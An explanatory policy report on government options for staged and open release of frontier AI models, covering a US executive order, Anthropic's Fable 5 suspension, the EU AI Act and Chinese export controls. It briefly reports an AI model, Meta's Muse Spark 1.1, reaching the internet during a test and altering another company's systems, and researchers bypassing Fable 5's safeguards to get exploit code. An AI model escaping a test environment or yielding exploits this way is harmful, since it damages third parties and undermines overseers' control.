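1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and so become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
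3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can help protect critical infrastructure.

This part of the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing a model. The order also doesn't mention weights, so it doesn't distinguish between hosted and downloadable models.

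The order supports graded release. The government sees the model first, selected partners get it next, and the public may get it later. Project Glasswing worked similarly, except that Anthropic chose the partners. The order covers only hacking, though, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology could fall outside it.

The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some people in industry wanted 14. Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the length matters to defenders. If, on average, defenders take six months to deploy protection and attackers take 12.6 months to find a substitute, then 14 days alone with the model would give defenders a 7 per cent chance of a head start. The chance would be 15 per cent with 30 days and 35 per cent with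 90. The real chances should be higher, because trusted partners get their own period of access after the government's. The order doesn't say how long that second period should last, although it is probably the more important one for defenders.

The order might help more by speeding up software repairs. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure that would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm those found, and decide which patches are most urgent. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, so a clearinghouse is a sensible response if it has enough skilled staff.

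Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out of a voluntary scheme may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner. They also see continuity with 2023, when the Biden White House got voluntary promises from leading developers to test their systems before release.

Keeping the tests classified is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. There seems to be less reason to hide roughly how capable a covered model is. METR made a similar complaint about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss, and a secret government threshold would be even harder for outsiders to challenge.

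### The August framework and its exemption

White House officials presented the voluntary framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Most of what is known about it comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. A test of an early version may miss abilities that the developer adds later.

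The framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes this as an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. Chinese developers were unlikely to take part anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that a voluntary American scheme was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

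Oddly, the government may examine a hosted model, which the developer could withdraw later, but not an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. One reason for the exemption is that open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, so officials may already have tested a hosted model with similar abilities. Another is that a government review of open models might grow into a requirement for permission to publish. The administration also seems to value the competition that open models provide. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration appeared more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of competition from Chinese models.

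The argument about capability doesn't really support an exemption, however, because an open model too weak to be worrying will fall below the threshold anyway. The exemption matters only for open models strong enough to be covered, which are the ones a government would most want to test before publication. The worry about licensing is more serious, but the order had already barred using the process to create a licence.

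Officials may have seen this problem. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. That would be much closer to graded release, because a model's capabilities would determine whether it qualified for review. But the White House had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not check whether it had made the change.

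The secrecy also affects defenders. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners is public. A water company that wants early access to a model would struggle to argue for it without knowing how the government chooses its partners.

As reported in early August, the framework supports graded release for closed models and leaves developers free to publish the weights of open models.

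### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order stating that it did not create mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require Anthropic to get a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

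Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5.21pm on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone that day.

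Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

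Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried on the exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported method added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do with other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though, and the government has not published its own evidence.

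The government's caution can also be defended. Officials had learned that someone could get past the safeguards on a very capable model, and they did not yet know the extent of the problem. Because Anthropic hosted the model, officials could stop its use while they investigated and restore it later. A short pause would have been easier to defend if it had affected fewer people and the government had given its reasons.

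In a letter on 18 June, some House members asked for an explanation of the action, which they described as a significant new use of export controls with implications for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

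On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

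OpenAI said on the same day that it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and was giving it only to a small group of vetted partners. No export order was involved, so it seems officials could get a staged release just by asking.

The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to share information about misuse. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to demand a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

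The order of 12 June restricted release. The arrangement of 26 June was a form of graded release, since it gave approved organisations the model before the public got it. But the government had not published criteria for approval, and nobody had planned the stages. The version with the weaker safeguards returned first because the Commerce Department trusted the organisations using it.

### Why nationality was hard to control

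The directive applied to foreign nationals, but it also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship. For example, these details would look much the same for a Canadian working in Texas as for her American colleagues.

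Many people also use a model without an account with its provider. For example, a company may build the model into its sales software and let hundreds of employees use it through one connection. The provider then sees the company's requests but not necessarily who wrote them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their foreign employees and contractors could reach the models indirectly, including through software agents that send requests automatically.

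Anthropic could in principle have asked every user for a passport, but not on a Friday evening. It would also have had to store many identity documents, and people could still have shared accounts.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided most of these difficulties by approving organisations and letting their foreign employees use the model. An organisation knows who its staff are, can limit their access, and has something to lose if one of them misuses the model. Health databases such as dbGaP rely on institutions for similar reasons. A government that wants to limit who can use a hosted model would probably do better to start with a list of organisations than with a rule about nationality.

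The legal basis for the directive is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether a provider has exported anything when a foreigner prompts its model and receives an answer. The model never leaves the provider's computers. If an answer doesn't count as an export, the government would need some other power to control hosted access.

Export controls have even less effect on weights that are already public, because the developer can no longer withdraw access. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is the large data centres that very big models need.

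Together, the directive and the August exemption create an awkward incentive to publish model weights. A company that hosts a powerful model may face a government review before release and a shutdown afterwards, while one that publishes its weights would avoid both. This probably won't persuade Anthropic or OpenAI to publish their best models, because they earn money by selling access, but it might influence a company that has not yet decided whether to publish.

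### Testing open models and paying for them

Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI, do much of the testing. Developers can give them access to a hosted model before release. Anthropic reports that AISI and the US government tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. It also reports that CAISI tested them again during the shutdown and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

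The evaluations of Chinese open-weight models described so far took place after the models became publicly available. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills. Webster (2026) says in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that an American and British analysis of recent Chinese models found them significantly behind in offensive hacking. By November, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on its simulated attacks, so the July assessment, even if it was right, was out of date within four months.

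Testing supports graded release, though it does not itself make a model more or less open. Developers need the results to judge marginal risk, and defenders need them to know when an open-weight model has caught up. These tests cannot change how the model they examine is released. To do that, an institute would need the weights before publication, and the developer would have to be willing to wait for the results.

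Governments can also add to the supply of open models. One example is the US Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative. A government that funds a model has more influence over its release than one that only tests it, because it can attach release terms to the funding. It can ask for the training code and data, which private developers seldom publish for large models, as well as the weights. Switzerland's public institutions released much of this with Apertus. A government could also ask for the weights to go first to vetted researchers if it was worried about the model's abilities.

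### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes mandatory duties and significant penalties, which Levi and colleagues contrast with the voluntary American approach. The duties depend partly on whether a model is open-source and whether it poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model, and make the weights and information about the architecture public.

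The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. The provider must then test the model, including with hostile prompts, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act doesn't forbid the provider from publishing the weights. But protecting a model from theft makes little sense once anyone can download it, and the provider must still reduce risks without being able to withdraw the downloaded copies.

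Computing power is a convenient threshold because it is easy to measure, but it is a rough guide to danger. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold. Evo 2 took less than a quarter of it, although its developers were worried enough about human viruses to leave them out of the training data. Evo 2 may also be too specialised to count as a general-purpose model. Improvements in training will also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. The Commission can designate other models, which helps if it notices them in time.

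The EU AI Act encourages full openness for models below its systemic-risk threshold, because developers have less paperwork if they publish the weights under an open licence. Gated downloads get no similar benefit. Meta's OPT-175B would not have qualified, because its weights went only to approved applicants for noncommercial use. An open-licence release of the same weights to everyone could have qualified, although it would have been less cautious. Above the threshold, the Act doesn't prescribe a form of release, but its duty to reduce risk gives developers a reason to consider staged release, gated downloads or hosted access.

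The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its main proposal on AI was to delay rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. It did not propose removing the open-source exemption for general-purpose models.

### China's proposed export controls

China's companies publish the most capable open-weight models, so Beijing's decisions may affect what people can download more than any other government's. Webster argues that Beijing has not settled on a policy. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Some observers took this as an endorsement of open weights, but in the same speech Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials had not considered models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi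 K3 an unacceptable risk.

Open models have benefited China by putting its technology into businesses around the world, and they may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also suit developers with too few chips to serve all their potential users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to crack down on open models, because people in China would still have to reach others through closely monitored platforms. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems could lead to a crackdown.

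On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

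The exemption for published technology mostly reflects the fact that nobody can take it back. The simplified licence could matter more. It will favour openness if officials routinely approve open-source exports, but restrict release if they start refusing the most capable models. It could also support graded release if they approved only some models or recipients. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not immediately stop leading Chinese models from becoming public.

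The Chinese draft also differs from the American directive in scope. It covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or an API. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic did apply to that kind of use. Under the draft, a foreigner using a model hosted in China would need no export licence, while a company installing a restricted model in a data centre abroad might. This distinction makes sense if the main concern is losing control of the weights, because the Chinese provider can still close the foreigner's account. It does much less to keep a dangerous capability from foreigners, who can use the hosted model until the provider notices what they are doing.

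## What would government support for granular release involve?

A government that wants developers to consider more than two kinds of release could set standards, test models, pay for research, buy or reward certain releases, offer legal protection in exchange for them, or make them compulsory. So far, most public debate has been about whether to restrict open weights at all.

### The July letter and the replies to it

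Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the arrival of Kimi K3 prompted the industry's open letter of 24 July, and that Anthropic became the most prominent company not to sign. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence. The copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 organisations.

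The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also ask for public help, including computing power for start-ups and researchers, and shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They do not propose any government test before release.

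Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

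Amodei disagreed with the letter on two points. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to organise. He wanted rigorous testing to settle such questions. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but is much less useful for estimating how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

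Anthropic sells hosted models and has never published weights, so it would gain if rules slowed its open-weight competitors. Masnick accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest too.

On 12 July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly better than GLM-5.2. Lambert thought that once officials had a right to review models, they would probably approve open ones much more slowly, because closed models are easier to secure and their makers lobby more effectively. In August, White House officials instead presented a framework that exempted open models, though they were soon considering whether to include them. The prediction looks too pessimistic so far, but any review without a deadline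 could still lead to the slow approvals Lambert described.

### Who would act and who would pay

| Instrument | Who acts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | A standards body or a national institute such as CAISI | Taxpayers a little, and companies in staff time |
| Public testing | A government institute, or private assessors it approves | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |
| Research access and computing | A science agency | Taxpayers, and companies that donate computing or access |
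| Procurement preferences | Agencies that buy AI | Those agencies, mostly from existing budgets |
| Payments on delivery | A legislature sets the sum and an agency judges the models | Taxpayers, but only if a model qualifies |
| Legal safe harbours | A legislature | Developers, through what they give in return, and the public if companies abuse the protection |
| Mandatory tiers | A regulator | Taxpayers or fee-payers, developers who must supply evidence, and users who must register |

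Public support would add most if it went to the components that companies publish least often. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma examined ten leading models from 2024 and 2025. Companies had published the weights of six, but only Nvidia had released the training code and some of the training data, for its Nemotron model. A programme that rewarded open weights alone would therefore spend its money on the component that companies already publish most often.

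### Standards and public testing

A technical standard could specify what a developer must do and report before calling a release "staged" or its training data "filtered". Customers could then compare models, and agencies could cite the standard in contracts.

Developers would have a reason to meet a standard if buyers asked for it. Nobel and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat openwashing as a deceptive trade practice if they had clear definitions to judge it by. This could give a voluntary standard some legal force without requiring anyone to get permission to publish a model.

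Standards fail when they go out of date or when the largest companies write them to fit their existing practices. A standard for one component can also leave out the effect of another. Nobel and colleagues point out that an open application gives its users little control if the underlying model is available only through a closed API.

Developers would have a stronger reason to test their own models first if they knew a government institute was going to test them, for example by fine-tuning the weights for hacking. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, even though it opposed restricting weights at the time.

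An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that the American government's risk review should cover open-weight models. It gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test because a contractor had set the test up wrongly. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and the article says that publishing them would be no reason to test that version less rigorously.

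The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every leading model. The Institute also thought a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories to assess.

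A deadline would prevent the endless review that Lambert fears, but it could also allow the release of an untested model. This matters less for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it. If the agency missed its deadline, a law could therefore let the developer offer hosted access immediately, but give the agency one extension of, say, 60 days before the developer could publish the weights. This would still be a real burden on an open-weight company, but the company could predict it.

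Testing can also fail if its criteria are secret, because developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the unpublished American framework as a de facto licensing system.

### Research access and computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that began as a pilot in 2024, provides researchers with computing power, data and access to models. Nobel and colleagues report that 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners have contributed resources, including time on a government supercomputer, NASA datasets, and access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

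Computing for research is cheap compared with training a leading model. Renting 12 H100 chips, enough to run Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision, costs about $35,000 a month at $4 an hour per chip. A thousand month-long projects would cost $35 million. If a government paid these costs, developers would have one less reason to refuse research access. The government could also require grant holders to document their experiments and share the data they produce.

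Nobel and colleagues write that the government could either provide public computers or subsidize the use of commercial ones. Public computers could make researchers more independent, but the government would need the skill to run them. Subsidies use capacity that already exists, but much of the money goes to the large cloud companies, and researchers become more dependent on them. If researchers rely on donated access to a model, the company can also stop donating it.

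*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes making leading laboratories publish small counterparts of their large models at their own expense. This should cost them little because they could reuse their data and infrastructure. Release would be compulsory and graded by capability. However, researchers would learn little from the small model about a dangerous skill that only the large one had.

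### Procurement and payments on delivery

An agency that buys AI can set requirements for each component. For example, Nobel and colleagues suggest that a contract could require open documentation and interfaces that work with other suppliers' products, even if the model stayed proprietary. Such requirements influence only companies that want the contract, but they may spread if a company finds it easier to offer every customer the same product.

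Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that agencies that benefit most from adapting a model and running it themselves should prefer secure, capable American open-weight models to closed ones. This preference might lead officials to buy a worse model. A company might also win a contract by publishing only the weights when the agency needed to know what was in the training data.

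Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment, which is a promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. Governments and charities have used such commitments to encourage vaccine development. The US government would set objective criteria for performance and safety, and promise a certain sum to American developers whose open-weight models met them. It would pay only on delivery. It would not take shares, so that it had no financial interest in any of the companies. Hedlin thinks the scheme would need tens of billions of dollars.

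The scheme is meant to help open-weight developers who struggle to raise money because investors expect less profit from a model whose weights are free. A credible promise of payment would make it easier for these developers to borrow or attract investment before training starts.

The amount seems less extravagant when the prize has to compensate companies for the risk of failure. Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop, and the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of meeting the criteria. If it expects no other income from the model, it needs a prize of at least $2 billion to break even on average ($500 million ÷ 0.25). Ten such prizes would cost $20 billion.

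Some of the prize money might go to developers who would have published anyway. Amazon, for instance, released Ergo's weights without a prize. Companies could also train their models for the tests, or the criteria could become too easy before anyone claimed the money. A more serious drawback of paying only for publication is that a developer that found a danger late in testing would lose the whole prize by withholding its weights.

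As Hedlin describes it, the commitment would reward only models that anyone can download. A government could adapt it to granular release by paying in stages. A developer might receive $500 million of a $2 billion prize for giving approved laboratories the weights, another $500 million for publishing its training code and describing its data, and the remaining $1 billion for publishing the weights after they passed tests that included hostile fine-tuning. A developer whose model failed those tests could still earn up to half the prize.

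The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, as calling open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage spending on the next generation of models. Ball also argues that if open weights dominated, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure. The Center replies that both claims misunderstand how markets create value. Hedlin's scheme would partly address Ball's first objection by helping pay for new models, but it would strengthen the second by making some developers depend on public money.

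Hedlin also suggests that closed laboratories consider selling distillation rights to American open-weight developers, who could then legally train on the outputs of the best closed models. This would cost the government nothing. However, the seller would help create a cheaper competitor, so it might charge more than most open-weight developers could afford.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

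Large AI companies want a legal safe harbour from antitrust law, which would protect them from liability for specified conduct. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anti-competitive agreements, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An agreement among leading laboratories to pause some of their development would be a hard case. An agreement to hold back weights until defenders had patched their systems might be too, because competitors would be jointly limiting supply.

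Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed bill meant to prevent this. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would let laboratories cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, laboratories that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

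The think tank argues, in part, that companies can't plan on a successor to the American open models they build on, because releases are voluntary and irregular, so many choose Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek. Published weights also let many companies host the same model, and competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

A laboratory would accept the exchange only if the protection were worth more than the sales it expected to lose. If courts would allow most safety cooperation anyway, a narrow safe harbour would be worth little. A broad one would be more attractive, but it might shield agreements that harm customers, such as an agreement to delay releasing cheaper models.

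A laboratory that wanted the protection but did not want to publish would have a reason to submit a model that failed the risk evaluation. The law could prevent this by requiring the laboratory to publish an older or less capable version that passed. This would also make the scheme more useful for granular release, because a laboratory with a dangerous model would still have to release a safer version.

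The length of the schedule would matter a great deal. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind closed ones, so if American laboratories published weights a year after the hosted version, developers might already have better Chinese models. Publishing after six months would make the American models more competitive but leave less time for evaluation and defence.

### Tiers run by regulators

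Toh and Jain would have public bodies decide who may use which models. Their MAIAM proposal has three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training, with deliberately limited models | Broad, and anonymous if users wish | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or gated |
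| 3. Frontier | The most capable systems and those with the most serious consequences | Approved organisations and purposes, with full records of use | Not publicly downloadable |

A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of error or misuse in its field, and its declared use and safety record. Each factor indicates a tier, and the highest one applies. For example, a programming assistant might belong in Tier 2 by capability and intended use, and in Tier 1 by field. If it can work for long periods with authority to take actions outside the program, it reaches level 3 on Toh and Jain's autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 4. That is a reason to place it in Tier 3, and if the regulator agrees, the whole system goes there.

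Toh and Jain also state the principle as a formula, *X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*). *X* is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloading. *B* is the most access a regulator should allow. *B* must not rise as capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*) or the consequences in the system's field (*D*) increase, and it must not fall as demonstrated safety (*S*) improves. Toh and Jain give no values for *B*, so a regulator couldn't use the formula to calculate how much access to allow.

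They consider letting developers assign their own tiers, which is fast but unverified, and having legislators set thresholds, which is slow and coarse. They prefer to have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. An international body would publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards for internet protocols.

Developers would have a strong incentive to produce safety evidence, because a system without it would get the narrowest access in its tier or go provisionally into the next tier up. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Özcan and colleagues also recommend.

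Under the rules, a system offered for operational use in controlling critical infrastructure belongs in Tier 3, however limited its abilities. A small model that helps run a local power grid would therefore not be publicly downloadable, although the utility might be safer running its own copy. Users can also turn a downloaded Tier 2 model into a Tier 3 agent by adding tools. If regulators classified models by everything users might build with them, they could put many ordinary models in the top tier.

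Toh and Jain accept that their tiers would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, and that some weights would still leak or be published in other countries. They expect the tiers to make uncontrolled frontier models rarer and more expensive to obtain, but not to eliminate them.

### Laws for separate components

Lawmakers could also change incentives through ordinary liability and copyright law. Nobel and colleagues argue that present rules sometimes reward the riskier release. A developer that publishes weights "as is" can argue that it had no control over how people used them, and open-source licences almost always disclaim liability. Publishing safety tests and operating records may carry more legal risk than publishing dangerous weights, because it gives potential plaintiffs evidence.

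Nobel and colleagues would consider narrowing the legal defences of developers who recklessly distribute high-risk components, while protecting disclosures that help others audit a system. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as a backstop for other safety duties and opposes a blanket safe harbour. But small teams may be unable to afford to defend a lawsuit, even one they would win. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that developers should not be liable indefinitely for what unknown third parties build. One compromise would limit liability to developers who skipped reasonable tests of what their weights could do after fine-tuning.

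Copyright law also discourages openness about training data, because listing sources makes it easier for writers and publishers to discover that a company used their work and to sue. Nobel and colleagues discuss a compulsory licence, like the one for digital music, that would let developers train on copyrighted works for standard fees, with lower fees for academics. The licence would make it less risky for developers to be open about their data, but it would be complicated to run and might underpay creators.

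Hardware policy also affects who can use the other components. Export controls on chips can prevent some people from running published weights, and public computing programmes can provide the hardware to run them.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

In the 1990s, American export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, to get a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals court found the licensing rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that applies before someone speaks. It then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the Bernstein rulings, though influential, did not settle the law for the whole country.

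Courts have also forbidden the publication of code. Nobel and colleagues cite a case in which a court blocked the release of a program that defeated DVD encryption, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can read them the way programmers read code. Rozenshtein, one of Nobel's co-authors, has argued elsewhere that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Michael Paradis, whom Nobel and colleagues cite for the opposing view, argues that regulations targeting large language models should face strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The question remains open, and the answer could differ by component, since a ban on publishing training code would be closer to Bernstein's case than a ban on publishing weights would be.

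A requirement to get federal approval before publishing weights would be much like the licence Bernstein had to seek. Mandatory tiers and binding tests before release could both be challenged on the same grounds. So could export controls on weights, because they would in practice prevent Americans from publishing them. American rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and anything posted publicly on Hugging Face or GitHub is available to foreigners.

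Grants, prizes and procurement preferences should be easier to defend, because a developer who declines the money can still publish. The government also generally has more freedom to choose what it funds than to restrict what people say. But a court might reject a funding condition that controlled what a company published outside the funded project. Requiring developers to release small models would raise a different problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak.

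### Which instruments would reach foreign developers?

Hedlin's payments are for American developers, and the Manhattan Institute's exchange is for laboratories that want protection from American antitrust law. Both would affect Chinese companies mainly through competition. Brookings expects people around the world to choose the best models wherever they are made, so American models that matched the Chinese ones could become widely used. That would help ordinary users who want a safer model, but an attacker could still download the least safe one.

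An American ban would have the same weakness. Lambert argues that it would be very easy to get round if China did not ban the same models. Just Security notes that the US administration favours open models as long as American companies provide them. A rule based on nationality may be reasonable for limiting foreign influence over a model's answers, but it makes less sense for preventing crime, because equally capable American weights would be just as useful to a criminal.

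Governments could apply some measures to foreign models without the developers' consent. Government institutes can test any weights once they are public, and tell defenders what to expect. American companies that host Chinese models are subject to American law, so the US government could require the larger hosts to test a model before offering it to customers, or to monitor its use for abuse. Nobel and colleagues consider making hosts liable for misuse that they could have foreseen and prevented, but warn that this might discourage companies from providing essential services. Rules for hosts would matter most for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few people can run at home, although customers could use a host in another country.

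Measures outside AI would work regardless of which model someone used. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that people who want to make a biological weapon still need materials, equipment, laboratory access and practical skill. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make a weapon harder to build whether the instructions came from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook.

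Foreign developers might adopt standards if their customers asked them to. Z.AI has co-written a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, which suggests that some Chinese companies want a say in the rules. Hedlin proposes that the United States share methods for making open-weight models safer, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

Testing before publication would need the cooperation of foreign governments. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons because they would endanger China too. Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had leading open-weight models of its own, since China could otherwise see proposed limits as an attempt to hold back its industry. An agreement between the two countries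 would still leave out developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, unless their governments joined.
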